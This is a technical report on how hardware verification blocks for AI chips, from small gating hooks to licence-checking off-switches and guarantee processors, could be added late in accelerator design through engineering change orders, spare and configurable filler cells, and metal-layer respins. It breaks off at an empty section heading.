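# Adding verification logic to an AI chip late in its design: engineering change orders, spare cells and metal-layer respins

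## What would be added, and how an accelerator gets from design to production

AI accelerators are chips built to train or run AI models. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs. Frontier AI development needs many of these chips and only a few companies supply them, so several proposals for agreements on AI would use the chips to gather evidence. These proposals assume that each accelerator has a verification block, which is circuitry that measures, attests to or limits the chip's use so that others can check compliance with a rule.

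If a government or a manufacturer decides today that accelerators must include such a block, one chip generation is already on sale, another is in the factory, and engineers are designing one or two more. Chip companies routinely change designs late, mostly to repair faults, and they have cheaper ways of doing it than starting again. Whether they could use those methods to add a verification block to a given generation depends on the size of the block and on how much of the design can still change. Governance proposals tend instead to give a single delay, in years, for the whole job.

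### Three sizes of block

Digital chips consist mainly of gates and flip-flops. A gate is a small group of transistors that computes one logical function, such as "output 1 only if both inputs are 1". A flip-flop stores one bit and updates it at each tick of the chip's clock. Engineers often give a circuit's size in gate equivalents, where one unit is the area of a simple four-transistor gate.

The smallest verification block, a gating hook, takes tens to hundreds of gates. It lets an existing controller on the chip permit, slow or stop one function, such as a link to other chips. In the simplest case, one flip-flop holds a permission bit written by the controller's firmware, and one gate combines that bit with the signal that starts a transfer. While the bit is zero, no transfer starts. Replacing the bit with a small counter would slow the link rather than close it. The hook contains no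 cryptography, so anyone who takes over the controller's firmware also controls the hook.

A licence-checking block does its own cryptography and disables nearby logic unless it has a valid licence. It is modelled on the off-switch that *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposed to counter the theft and diversion of chips. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance, a stored number, is zero, and the logic it controls does not run. The block generates a 128-bit random number, the nonce, from a ring oscillator (a loop of gates whose irregular timing supplies the randomness). The chip sends the nonce to a licensing authority, probably through the chip's owner, and the authority signs a licence valid only for that nonce. The block then checks the signature against a public key hard-wired into the circuit and, if the signature is valid, raises the allowance by a set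 amount. Each authorised operation lowers the allowance by one, and at zero the logic halts until another licence arrives.

The nonce prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. The block holds only a public key, so an attacker with a microscope has no secret to extract. Petrie chose a switch that needs constant renewal because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded, offline chip in an unknown place.

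Petrie bases the size estimate on the signature circuit, which is by far the largest part of each block. Allowing about 9,000 gates for it, at four transistors per gate, gives roughly 40,000 transistors per block. An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors, so one block would use about a two-millionth of the chip's transistors, and 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5%. The design spreads thousands of blocks among the computing logic so that an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the circuits they control.

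That gate count is on the low side. It comes from *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs* (Wenger and Hutter, 2011), which describes a processor of 8,958 gate equivalents. The processor works in a 163-bit field, which is small by current standards, and needs 285,000 clock cycles for a point multiplication, the main operation in checking an elliptic-curve signature. At 1 GHz that would take about 0.3 milliseconds, which is fast enough, but longer keys need more gates. *Low-Resource Hardware Design of an Elliptic Curve Processor for Contactless Devices* (Wenger, Feldhofer and Felber, 2010) describes a 192-bit signature processor of 11,686 gate equivalents. Engineers at CSEM, a Swiss research centre, report 17,000 for a 256-bit accelerator circuit, not counting the processor that drives it. With 17,000 gates per block in Petrie's calculation, the share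 for 10,000 blocks rises to 0.85% of an H100, which a new design could still easily accommodate. A late change is harder because the layout may have no room for the thousands of gates that even one block needs.

The guarantee processor is much larger still. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), written for the British research agency ARIA, proposes it as part of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. This programmable processor would sit between the accelerator and the outside world, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, and check the accelerator's workloads against rules. It could sign a statement that a training run stayed below a compute limit, without revealing anything else about the model. It could also block the accelerator if the owner had not installed a required update.

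To do this it needs to see a great deal. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, list the possible sources:

- the accelerator's memory, which holds the state of the workload and allows checks on a model's architecture
- the instructions that reach the accelerator
- traffic between accelerators, without which one chip's share of a distributed training run looks like ordinary matrix multiplication
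- performance counters, such as counts of arithmetic operations
- power consumption, which is hard to falsify without physical modification

The guarantee processor also needs an accurate clock, a source of random numbers, cryptographic hardware and a secure way to receive updates. To back promises about future use, it must be able to control the accelerator as well as observe it. In Petrie and Aarne's stronger version, data and instructions can enter the accelerator only through a component they call an interlock, and the guarantee processor reads and controls the flow.

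Such a position demands high performance. By their figures, an H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory, compared with 900 gigabytes a second over the links to neighbouring chips and 128 gigabytes a second over the connection to the wider network. They would also like the guarantee processor to recompute the work of one of the 192 compute units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, or about half a percent of the chip's capacity. If transistor count rises in proportion to capacity, that means hundreds of millions of transistors, very roughly ten thousand times as many as in a licence-checking block, though this estimate is not theirs. They note that existing processor designs could serve for a minimal version. The guarantee processor could also sit off the accelerator's die, as a separate small die in the same package, part of the memory stack, or a device on the network connection.

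### From architecture to tape-out

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides the path from product plan to volume production into thirteen stages, which in practice overlap and loop back. Each stage rules out some kinds of change.

In the planning and architecture stages, the company chooses a manufacturing process, splits the chip into functional units and gives each an area budget. It also sets the bandwidth of the memory and the on-chip network. A guarantee processor on the main data path affects all of these, so this is the natural time to add one. A lithography machine can expose at most 26 by 33 millimetres at a time, and large accelerators already nearly fill that area, so anything added has to displace something else.

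Engineers next write the RTL, or register-transfer level code, which describes how data moves between flip-flops at each clock tick. Wong and colleagues put the share of this code that a company writes itself at only 20 to 30% in most large chips; the rest comes from licensed, ready-made blocks. Petrie relies on this when calling the addition of security blocks a standard procedure, and at this stage that seems right. Much of the work lies in testing the design in simulation, which can take up to 70% of the whole project's effort. (Engineers call this testing "verification", a sense unrelated to the verification of an agreement.)

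Once the tests meet their targets, the company declares an RTL freeze, after which its rules allow bug fixes but no new functions. Each fix is made through an engineering change order (ECO), a local edit that avoids repeating the whole design flow but still requires new tests and a check that the edited circuit matches its description. A verification block is a new function, so to add one after the freeze, the company would have to waive its own rule before addressing any technical questions.

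Synthesis software then turns the RTL into a netlist, the list of the chip's gates and the connections between them. It picks the gates from a library of standard cells, small layouts of uniform height that fit together in rows. Placement gives every cell a position on the die, and routing draws the wires between them. At this point engineers also fill the gaps, partly with spare cells, which are unused gates and flip-flops that a later wiring change can put to use. They can also use configurable filler cells, which hold uncommitted transistors and take their function from the metal above them.

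Before release, engineers must show that every signal arrives on time, that the supply voltage stays high enough across the die and that the layout obeys the factory's rules, whose manual can exceed a thousand pages. A gate added at this stage needs an empty spot, free wiring tracks to reach it and some slack in the timing of every signal it touches. Ten new gates may well meet these conditions, but nine thousand in one area are much less likely to.

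Tape-out is the release of the finished layout for mask making. A mask is a plate that carries the pattern for one manufacturing step, and the chip needs a set of them. Wong and colleagues put the price of one advanced set at tens of millions of dollars. A change made after tape-out requires new masks in addition to the engineering time it would have taken before.

Typical durations are given for groups of these stages. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* gives one and a half to two years for designing a custom chip from scratch. *Defying Moore*, an article on the economics of AI chips, puts the typical time from RTL to bring-up, the first tests of real silicon, at about 18 months. Manufacture and packaging take perhaps four to six of those months, which leaves roughly a year between the start of RTL and tape-out.

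Some companies now move faster. OpenAI (2026) reports that Jalapeño, an accelerator it developed with Broadcom for running language models, took nine months from initial design to tape-out, which it believes is a record for advanced chips. Tom's Hardware cites Broadcom's extensive reuse of earlier logic as one explanation. A nine-month cycle gives regulators less time to add a requirement to a design already under way, but it also shortens the wait for the next design to begin.

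### Base layers, metal layers and packaging

The factory builds a chip from the bottom up. It has to form the transistors in the surface of the wafer, because they need crystalline silicon of very high quality and the wafer is that crystal. Some of the steps in making transistors run at around 1,000 °C. Copper wiring and its insulation would not survive that heat, so the factory finishes the transistors before adding the wiring at a few hundred degrees.

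The lower layers, called base layers, form the transistors. The metal layers above them contain wires, the insulation between the wires, and vertical connections called vias. Wong and colleagues count from 10 metal layers in a cheap phone chip to 19 in a high-performance AI processor. The lowest metal layers connect transistors within a cell, the middle ones connect cells within a functional unit, and the thick top layers distribute power and the clock signal.

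This order of work allows a late change called a metal-only respin, in which a company orders new masks for some metal layers and keeps the old masks for the base layers. The new metal can change what the chip does by reconnecting gates, without moving any transistors. It cannot add transistors, so every gate and flip-flop that a new block needs must already be in the base layers, either idle or dispensable.

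Estimates of fabrication time differ. Wong and colleagues give three to four months for fabrication, but elsewhere give 8 to 12 weeks from tape-out to first silicon. They add that a company can pay for priority treatment that saves several weeks. EMSNow, an electronics trade outlet, gives an average of 12 weeks for a finished wafer and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. Leading accelerators use advanced processes, so the longer figures are the safer guide for volume production. The shorter ones suit a first batch of samples for which the company has paid for priority.

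The manufacturer then packages the die, mounting it on a base that connects it to the outside and, for an accelerator, usually joining it to memory stacks and often to other logic dies. ECIA, a trade association for electronic components, allows 4 to 8 weeks for final assembly and test. The manufacturer can still add a verification block on a separate die at this stage if the accelerator die already has a connection for it.

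### First silicon, steppings and volume production

A0 is the first version of a chip to come back from the factory. Engineers test it on special boards, trace its faults and work around them in firmware where they can. According to Wong and colleagues, A0 rarely goes into production, and most teams budget time for further steppings, the numbered silicon versions of one product.

A minor stepping, from A0 to A1, typically changes a few masks in the metal layers. A major stepping, from A0 to B0, goes back through design, testing and layout and usually needs a full set of new masks. Before paying for an A1, engineers can test its wiring changes on a finished chip with a focused ion beam, which cuts and adds individual wires. This process is too slow for modifying chips in quantity.

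An expected stepping is an opportunity to add a verification block. If a company is going to buy new metal masks anyway to repair faults, a small addition can share the cost and much of the delay. If the chip already works, the addition alone would have to justify the full cost and delay.

Once a stepping passes its tests, the company qualifies it for sale. Reliability trials at high temperature usually take 72 to 168 hours, and system makers test the chip on reference boards with drivers and operating systems. According to EMSNow, raising yields and volumes takes around 24 weeks. Jalapeño's schedule is similar in length. OpenAI had engineering samples running in the laboratory in June 2026 and planned first deployment by the end of the year. Adding 24 weeks to the 18 months reported in *Defying Moore* gives about two years from the start of RTL to volume production, if no unplanned stepping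 is needed.

During volume production, the factory uses the same set of masks on wafer after wafer, and a new mask affects only wafers that have not yet reached the step that uses it. For chips already in customers' hands, the remaining options are added devices and new firmware. The firmware would run on the security subsystem, which is the processor, boot ROM, fuses and cryptographic circuits that already check a chip's firmware and prove its identity.

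### How late each route stays open

Several of the routes below have two deadlines, one for preparing the chip and a later one for making use of the preparation.

| Route | What the chip must already have | Last stage at which the route is open | Chips it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| New block in the RTL | Area in the floorplan | RTL freeze | All chips of that design |
| ECO before the masks exist | Empty area, free wiring tracks, timing slack | Tape-out | All chips of that design |
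| Spare cells or configurable filler cells | The cells themselves, placed before tape-out | Tape-out with the original masks; any later stepping with new metal masks | Wafers that have not yet received the changed metal layers |
| Metal-only respin | Enough idle or dispensable transistors in the base layers | End of volume production | Wafers that have not yet received the changed metal layers |
| Major stepping with new base layers | Room on the die, or something to remove | End of volume production | Wafers started with the new masks |
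| Room reserved in advance | Area and connections set aside during architecture and placement | Any later stepping | Wafers made with the new masks |
| Separate die in the package | A connection on the accelerator die | Packaging | Chips not yet packaged |
| Separate device on the board or network connection | A free slot or a replaceable part | After sale | Installed chips to which someone can fit the device |
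| Firmware on the security subsystem | A processor with suitable access, and the manufacturer's signature on the update | After sale | Installed chips that accept the update |

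## Changing the design before the masks are made

Until tape-out, an accelerator exists only as files, and engineers can still edit any layer of it. Once the masks are made, an ECO has to leave some layers unchanged, as *Answers to Top 10 Questions on Performing ECOs in EDI System* explains (wally1, 2013, on the blog of the design-software company Cadence). Before tape-out, engineers use an ECO to preserve most of the layout work they have already done. Turning a netlist into a layout usually takes longer than any other part of the design flow, because engineers repeat it several times to meet their targets, according to *Engineering Change Order for Combinational and Sequential Design Rectification* (Jiang, Kravets and Lee, 2020).

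Companies use ECOs for more than fixing faults. *Accelerate SoC Design Flow with Functional ECO* (Palepu and Patil, 2022), written for Synopsys, another design-software company, lists critical new features among the reasons for changing RTL after the freeze. Waiving the freeze for a verification block would therefore be unusual but not unknown.

### From edited RTL to edited layout

Suppose a company has frozen its RTL and then decides that a link between chips should work only while a permission bit is 1. The steps below combine a netlist flow with a layout flow. *ECO Flow Integration Based on Mask-configurable Logic and Conformal ECO* (Petit and Challier, 2012) describes the netlist flow, and *Intuitive ECO Synthesis for High Performance Circuits* (Ren, Puri and colleagues, 2013) tests the layout flow on IBM microprocessors.

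1. Engineers compare the old RTL with the revised RTL and list the modules that differ. They also confirm that the old RTL still matches the netlist in the layout.
2. They synthesise the revised RTL into a new netlist, with the same software and version as before, so that the two netlists have a similar structure.
3. Software compares the new netlist with the one in the layout, one logic cone at a time. A logic cone is the set of gates that feeds one flip-flop or output.
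4. Where two cones differ, the software generates a patch, a small circuit that replaces part of the old logic. It leaves the clock network and test circuits as they were.
5. Layout software puts the patch's gates into empty spots and keeps every existing gate where it is.
6. It resizes the new gates or adds buffers where a signal is too weak. If timing still fails, it also adjusts gates a few steps away. The router then draws the new wires.
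7. Engineers recheck timing and supply voltage, repair what fails with further small ECOs, and only then check the layout's geometry and wiring. Silicon Sprint's *Module 4*, a course on this stage, teaches the same order.

The second step can be slow. Palepu and Patil report that synthesis of one partition, a section of the chip that engineers lay out separately, sometimes takes days, even if the edit is only a few lines long. Synthesis can also make the old and new netlists differ in places that have nothing to do with the edit, so the comparison that follows produces a larger patch. This can happen when a register that always held the same value in the old design no longer does so in the new one, because the synthesis software may then merge, copy or remove different registers. To avoid this, some teams switch off optimisations in the original synthesis, which sacrifices some performance.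 Kravets, Lee and Jiang (2019), in *Comprehensive Search for ECO Rectification Using Symbolic Sampling*, also find that heavily optimised netlists usually look unlike the revised version. Accelerator designers optimise heavily, so they are likely to face this problem.

Synopsys sells a tool that finds the changed region in the RTL and synthesises only that region. The company claims that, in the best cases, turnaround is ten times faster and patches are five times smaller.

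### How software proves two circuits equivalent

The comparisons in this flow rely on logic equivalence checking. The software pairs each flip-flop in one netlist with its counterpart in the other. It then treats the flip-flops' outputs as inputs to the logic and their inputs as outputs, which leaves two circuits without memory. For each pair of outputs, it adds a gate that produces a 1 when they differ. A satisfiability solver, a program that searches for inputs that make a logical formula true, then looks for an input that produces a 1. If the solver proves that none exists, the two cones agree on every input. Simulation could not prove this for a cone with 100 inputs, because it would have to try about 10^30 input combinations.

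The software can reduce computation by first simulating both circuits and then sending the solver only the pairs of internal signals that behaved alike, as Ren and colleagues do.

All this depends on pairing the flip-flops. Without those pairs, the software has to compare how the circuits behave over many clock cycles, which Jiang and colleagues describe as much harder in theory and in practice. Engineers therefore prefer edits that leave the existing registers unchanged. A successful check proves only that the netlist matches the revised RTL, which may itself be insecure.

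### When a patch at one signal exists

Let x stand for all the inputs of a circuit, including the outputs of its flip-flops, and let G(x) be the output the revised design should give. If we disconnect one signal t inside the old circuit from the gate that drives it and treat t as a free input, the old circuit's output becomes F(x,t). A patch is a new function p(x) that drives t so that F(x,p(x)) = G(x) for every x.

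For any particular x, t can only be 0 or 1. If t = 0 gives a wrong output, p must be 1 for that x, and if t = 1 gives a wrong output, p must be 0. If both values give the right output, p can take either. If both give a wrong output, nothing that the patch does to t can help. So a patch at t exists exactly when no input x satisfies both

F(x,0) ≠ G(x) and F(x,1) ≠ G(x).

Suppose a circuit starts a transfer when there is a request (r), the link is ready (k) and data is waiting (d). Its internal enable signal is t = r AND k, and its output is t AND d. The revised design should also require a valid licence (v), so G(x) = r AND k AND d AND v.

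| Value of t | Output of the old circuit | Inputs for which that output is wrong | What the patch must do there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | r, k, d and v are all 1 | Produce 1 |
| 1 | d | d is 1 and at least one of r, k and v is 0 | Produce 0 |

No input appears in both rows, so a patch exists. When d is 0, the patch can output either value. The function r AND k AND v meets both requirements. The old circuit already computes r AND k, so the patch is one AND gate that combines the old enable signal with v. Ren and colleagues illustrate their method with an edit of the same form, which makes a reset signal depend on three conditions instead of two.

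The condition fails if the circuit can bypass t. Suppose a debug signal o can also start a transfer, so the old output is t OR o, and the revised design should block both routes when there is no licence. When o is 1 and v is 0, the output should be 0, but the old circuit gives 1 whatever the value of t. The patch then has to go at the output itself, where a working patch always exists. But if whoever revised the RTL forgot to block the debug signal, G would still allow the bypass, and the software would preserve it.

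In 2010, Wu, Yang and colleagues proved a more general version that also limits which signals the patch may read, in *A Robust Functional ECO Engine by SAT Proof Minimization and Interpolation Techniques*. A patch that reads only the signals V exists exactly when no two inputs give the same values on V but require different outputs from the patch. In the example, V could be the old enable signal and v. The software derives the patch from the solver's proof that no such pair exists. It first extracts an interpolant, a function of V that is 1 wherever the patch must be 1 and 0 wherever it must be 0, and then simplifies it.

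Many edits need patches at several signals, which makes the mathematics much harder. If each patch may read only its own set of signals, the worst-case running time grows at least exponentially. Practical tools therefore rely on shortcuts, such as repairing one signal at a time.

### Why a new block is more than a patch

The AND gate in the example needs a source for v, which in a gating hook is one new flip-flop. A licence-checking block has far more state: 128 flip-flops for the nonce, a counter for the allowance, and storage for the numbers in the signature calculation. None of this state has a counterpart in the old netlist.

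Patch algorithms help little here because they save gates by reusing old logic. Tung, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Rectification Signal Validation for Optimal Functional ECO Patch Generation*, describe a major family of these algorithms as particularly effective for functional bugs. Jiang and colleagues discuss patches that contain their own flip-flops but note that researchers have rarely studied them. In practice, engineers would synthesise the new block separately, insert it whole, and use the ECO tool only to connect it to the old logic. The connection might take a handful of gates, but the block still takes 9,000 or more regardless of the algorithm.

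Inserting the logic separately lets engineers check that it has not changed the chip's logical behaviour while a licence is valid. With v held at 1, an equivalence check can prove that the edited chip matches the original at every original flip-flop and output.

Petit and Challier put the size of a traditional ECO at 3 to 4% of a design. By that standard, 9,000 gates would be an ordinary ECO in a functional unit of 225,000 to 300,000 gates, and a 17,000-gate version would need a unit of roughly twice that size. Room is a tighter limit. In one test circuit, Petit and Challier aimed to fill 70% of the area with cells. If engineers were willing to raise the density to 80%, they would have to spread 9,000 new gates over a region that already holds 63,000. The new gates would lie among the old ones, with longer wires between them and more competition for wiring tracks. (These estimates are arithmetic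 from the two percentages, not results that Petit and Challier report.)

### What each freeze closes

Companies freeze a design in stages. In a university tape-out, UCB EE290C's *Design Schedule Milestones* put the RTL freeze a few weeks before the final layout of the chip's parts. Once that layout was final, students could edit only the layout that joins the parts. Large accelerators have more stages and longer gaps between them. Each freeze affects the three sizes of verification block differently.

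The main burden of breaking the RTL freeze is new testing. A gating hook might change a few lines, as did the IBM edits that Ren and colleagues studied, which changed between one and six. A licence-checking block is a new module, and engineers would have to test what happens when a licence is valid, forged, reused or late. A guarantee processor that can hold back data on its way to memory changes the behaviour of the whole chip, so engineers would have to redo most of the simulation.

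At the floorplan freeze, the company fixes the size and position of each functional unit and the channels between them. A gating hook fits inside an existing unit. A licence-checking block may fit if a unit has enough empty area, but otherwise a unit has to grow and its neighbours have to move. The freeze is the practical deadline for adding a guarantee processor, unless the company has already reserved space for it.

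Next, each new flip-flop must be connected to a suitable branch of the clock tree, the network of buffers that delivers the clock signal to every flip-flop at nearly the same moment. The remaining difference in arrival times is called skew. In the Cadence forum thread *clock ECO flow*, Vembu asked which level of the tree to use for a few late additions, and another user pointed out that spare flip-flops would already be connected. A few extra flip-flops do little harm. When Petit and Challier's flow added six to an automotive chip, the main clock's skew changed by about 1%. A licence-checking block adds hundreds and would probably need its own branch. It could run on a slower clock, since a signature check at 100 MHz would still take only about 3 milliseconds, but signals passing between the two clocks would then need extra circuitry to prevent errors.

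Engineers also link flip-flops into long shift registers, called scan chains, so that a factory tester can load a pattern, run the chip for a cycle and read out the result. The factory cannot properly test a new flip-flop that isn't in a chain. A gating hook's flip-flop can join the nearest chain with room, but adding hundreds of flip-flops requires another chain or a rearrangement of the existing ones, as well as new test patterns. Scan chains can also expose the data held in a security circuit, which is another reason to connect new flip-flops carefully.

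Final timing is the last obstacle. Slack is how long before its deadline a signal reaches a flip-flop, and negative slack means the signal arrives too late. Ren and colleagues compared two ways of making the same changes to 12 sections of IBM microprocessors. In one section, the worst slack fell from 2.6 picoseconds to −12.8 after a 27-gate patch, and to −129.1 after an older tool's 605-gate patch. In another, it rose from 1.9 picoseconds to 8.7 after an 8-gate patch, but fell to −33.7 after the older tool's 456-gate patch.

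The layout changes were also larger than the patches themselves. The smaller patches contained 223 gates in total, but by the end of the layout flow the software had added 1,256 gates, deleted 556 and moved or resized 775. Some of these changes repaired timing faults that predated the ECO, and worst slack summed over all 12 sections improved by 14%. A small edit can evidently be made at this stage without harm, but engineers should plan for layout changes several times its size.

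The number of checks rises in the last month before tape-out. A practitioner on Cadence's community site advises starting to fix chip-level layout errors about a month before tape-out and beginning the full comparison of layout with netlist at least three or four weeks before. Any functional change after that means repeating some of those checks. A gating hook could still be worth adding. A licence-checking block would be risky unless space had been reserved for it, and a guarantee processor would require a new schedule.

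### One block in reserved space, or thousands among the computing logic

A single licence-checking block is easiest to add in an empty rectangle that already has power, a clock branch and a place in a scan chain. Engineers can lay out the block separately and run a few wires to the logic it controls, so they disturb little else. But an attacker has only that one block to defeat.

Petrie's design instead spreads thousands of blocks through the computing logic, which he acknowledges could complicate physical design. The blocks need little area in total, but engineers have to find room for each one, connect it to the clock and check its timing. Each block also needs a path that carries its nonce out and its licence in.

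Repetition would save much of this work. An Nvidia Blackwell chip has 192 compute units, so 10,000 blocks would come to about 52 per unit. If the units share one layout, engineers could edit it once and copy the result. But they would be changing the part of the chip that they have optimised most, and every copy would have the same flaws. Petrie also recommends several physical layouts and several kinds of cryptography, so that one weakness does not defeat every block, though each added variety would reduce the work saved.

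Petrie suggests easing the timing problem by placing blocks in parts of a pipeline with more slack. A pipeline divides a computation into stages separated by flip-flops, and a stage that finishes early has time for another gate. Petrie notes that the blocks can control almost any essential function, such as a switch that sends data packets left or right according to one bit of their address, so designers have many stages to choose from.

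This works well for the attachment. The "licence valid" signal rarely changes, so the block can store it in a flip-flop beside the gate it controls, and the data passes through only one extra gate. The signature circuit lies outside the data path, so it can run slowly without delaying the data. But the 9,000 gates still need empty area, however much timing slack there is. Designers know the true slack only after routing, and by then the layout software may have used it up by choosing smaller, slower gates to save power. In 10 of the 12 IBM sections, the worst path had negative slack even before the ECO, although other paths in the same sections may have had plenty.

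The stage with the most slack also may not be a good place for security, because a workload might be able to avoid it. Petrie wants an audit to confirm that every computing and routing path passes through several blocks. The suggestion is therefore most useful while engineers are still writing RTL and can choose the stages, reserve the area and protect the slack together. If they are adding thousands of blocks after the floorplan freeze, most of the work remains even if they follow it.

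### What automated tools have achieved

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) also tested patch generation in *DeepCell*. They added a neural network to an existing ECO tool so that it would consider fewer candidate signals, and ran the modified tool on 20 circuits from a 2017 contest. Azadi, Rigge and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based ECO and Patch Generation for High-Level Synthesis*, worked at an earlier stage of design, high-level synthesis, which generates RTL from code that resembles ordinary software. Their tool patches the graph of operations from which Google's XLS software produces the RTL.

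| Test | Circuits | Size of circuit | Size of patch | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 10 benchmark cases | 794 to 30,938 nodes | 1 to 122 | 1 second to 7 minutes |
| Ren and colleagues | 12 microprocessor sections | 3,427 to 105,620 gates | 1 to 58 gates | 1 to 25 minutes |
| Shi and colleagues | 20 contest circuits | 6 to 34,002 gates | 1 to 746 gates in the 17 solved | Under 1 second to almost 2 hours |
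| Azadi and colleagues | 7 high-level designs | 54 to 988 operations | 18 to 778 edits in the 6 that needed a patch | Under a minute to over an hour |

The IBM results are the most relevant to a gating hook because they come from real changes to commercial processors, whereas Wu and colleagues made most of their test cases by altering circuits at random. In the contest results, the size of the circuit matters less than the number of places to repair. One circuit of more than 30,000 gates needed a 5-gate patch, which took about a second. Another, with about 2,000 gates and eight signals to repair, took almost two hours and ended with a 746-gate patch. Three more reached the two-hour limit without a result, one of them with fewer than 2,000 gates.

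High-level synthesis makes design changes harder because a small change in the source can spread widely. When Azadi and colleagues refined how a filter handled multiplication by zero, the patch required 778 insertions and deletions in a graph of 593 operations and 1,037 connections. Such a change can also move operations to different clock cycles, which alters the registers and disrupts the matching between old and new registers that equivalence checks depend on. Their tool is designed to keep each old operation in its original cycle, and it did so for roughly 78 to 92% of operations in the four designs where the schedule changed.

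Azadi and colleagues claim full functional correctness, but equivalence checks on the final RTL passed for only four of their seven designs. Two others passed only at the earlier operation level and showed mismatched registers in the RTL. No equivalence check confirmed the patch for the seventh, a histogram circuit, because the RTL check did not finish and the operation-level checker could not handle that type of design.

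Language models have also been used in this field, though not yet to design or attach a new function. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *WaveletECO*, trained a model with 9 billion parameters to choose successive repairs of timing and electrical faults, which could speed up the rechecking after an edit. For FPGAs, chips that users can reconfigure after manufacture, *PACT* (2026) notes that late tuning still relies heavily on experts working by trial and error.

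At four transistors per gate, an H100 accelerator has the equivalent of 20 billion gates, about 190,000 times as many as the largest test circuit. This ratio overstates how much harder the tools' task would be on an accelerator, because much of the chip consists of memory or repeated units and engineers can run the tools on one partition at a time. The results are encouraging for a gating hook, which is similar to the edits in these tests. But none of the tests in the table added a self-contained block of thousands of gates. Petit and Challier came closer in size when they changed about 10% of a 50,000-gate encryption circuit and completed its placement and routing, but they had prepared for the change by building a fifth of the original circuit from configurable cells.

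## Building new logic from spare cells and configurable filler cells

Once the base-layer masks exist, a new circuit can use only transistors already in the design. Most large chips have some idle gates, which engineers include to repair faults they expect to find in first silicon. But they plan for repairs that need only a few gates, while a licence-checking block needs about 9,000 and a guarantee processor needs far more.

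### How a spare cell joins the circuit

Designers usually group spare cells into small modules and scatter them across the chip, according to *Metal ECO implementation using Mask Programmable cells* (2015), by Wadhwa and Gupta of the chip company NXP. A minimal module has buffers, inverters, NAND and NOR gates, multiplexers (which select one of several inputs), flip-flops and latches. The spares' outputs connect to nothing, but small tie cells hold their inputs at 0 or 1, because an unconnected input could drift to a voltage in between. Spare flip-flops are also connected to the clock from the start, according to *Spare Gates*, a course handout by Baas from the University of California, Davis.

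To add a gating hook, engineers look for a spare flip-flop and a spare AND gate near the signal that starts a transfer. If there is no AND gate, a NAND gate followed by an inverter does the same job with slightly more delay. The layout software disconnects these cells from their tie cells and connects the flip-flop, which will hold the permission bit, to the controller that will set it. It then feeds the bit and the original start signal into the AND gate and connects the gate's output to the start signal's original destination. These edits change only wires and vias. The flip-flop needs a reset input to guarantee that it starts at 0 when the chip powers on. Otherwise, the link might open before the firmware has set the bit.

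Synopsys's layout tool checks whether an edit is feasible and stops it if the chip lacks a spare of the right type, according to *Advanced Synthesis ECOs with Gate Array Fillers* (Shah, 2014), a master's thesis supervised at Nordic Semiconductor. When an edit disconnects an old gate, the tool keeps that gate as a spare for later edits.

A spare cell's distance matters as much as its type. Kumar, Saxena and colleagues (2013) point out in *Novel Spare Cell Architecture* that a spare that is too far away may be useless because of wire delay or a lack of wiring tracks. Designers cannot fill every gap with spares, because they also need room for decoupling capacitors, which supply brief surges of current when many gates switch together. The paper proposes a spare cell that works as a capacitor until new metal turns it into a gate, at which point the capacitor is lost.

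### How metal gives a filler cell its function

Filler cells close the gaps between working cells so that the power rails and the doped regions under the transistors stay continuous. Configurable filler cells do this too, but they also contain uncommitted transistors for later use.

The same transistors can form different gates, depending on how the metal connects them. In a digital gate, p-type transistors connect the output to the supply voltage, which represents a 1, and n-type transistors connect it to ground, which represents a 0. Two of each form a NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1, if the metal connects the p-type pair in parallel and the n-type pair in series. Swapping the two arrangements makes a NOR gate, whose output is 1 only when both inputs are 0. Larger functions take several neighbouring cells. *ECO Optimization Using Metal-Configurable Gate-Array Spare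 Cells* (Chang, Jiang and Chang, 2013) describes a library in which an inverter takes one tile, the smallest unit, and a flip-flop takes six.

This flexibility makes the cells slower and larger. Cells made this way were on average 20% slower than standard cells of the same drive strength. They are larger because their transistors are not tailored to any one function and the layout must leave room for different wiring.

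Configurable cells save power while idle. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and an ordinary spare leaks like any working gate. Wadhwa and Gupta compared versions of one block in a 28 nm process. About 1,000 ordinary spares raised its leakage by 0.2%, while configurable fillers added nothing. They put the saving for a whole chip with 44,500 spares at about 110 milliwatts, which matches the block's result scaled by the number of spares.

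The two kinds of cell also need different masks. An ordinary spare is already a complete gate, so engineers change only the wiring between cells. A configurable cell also needs new metal inside it and, in some libraries, new contacts, which connect the transistors to the first metal layer. *V1 and Higher Layers Programmable ECO Standard Cells*, a Qualcomm patent (Sahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2017), gives the number of masks for the first metal layer and the vias below it as three in a 14 nm process and six in a 10 nm process. The number rises because the factory has to print very fine patterns in several exposures, each with its own mask.

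The invention fixes those two layers in advance and sets the function using the layers from the next vias upward. In the example layout, only 2 of 13 gate lines form transistors, although the patent describes the extra area as slight. The patent concerns FinFETs, transistors with raised fins, which became standard below about 20 nm.

| | Ordinary spare cell | Configurable filler cell | Cell with its first metal layer fixed |
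|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Fixed when placed | Any gate or flip-flop in the library, given enough adjacent cells | Set by later wiring |
| Leakage while idle | Similar to a working gate | None if its transistors are unconnected | Not reported |
| Lowest layer that changes | Wiring between cells | Contacts, or the vias below the first metal layer | Vias above the first metal layer |
| Main drawback | The right type may not be nearby | Slower, larger and needs more new masks | Larger still |

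Multiple exposures also restrict where configurable cells can go. *Method and System for Generating Layout Diagram for Semiconductor Device* (2021), a US patent application, requires the spacing between cells to divide evenly into the distance between power lines and to be a multiple of the number of masks for that layer. Cells spaced this way fit together without gaps. If the power lines are 24 grid units apart and the layer has two masks, the spacing can be 2, 4, 6, 8, 12 or 24 units.

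### Where engineers should put spare cells

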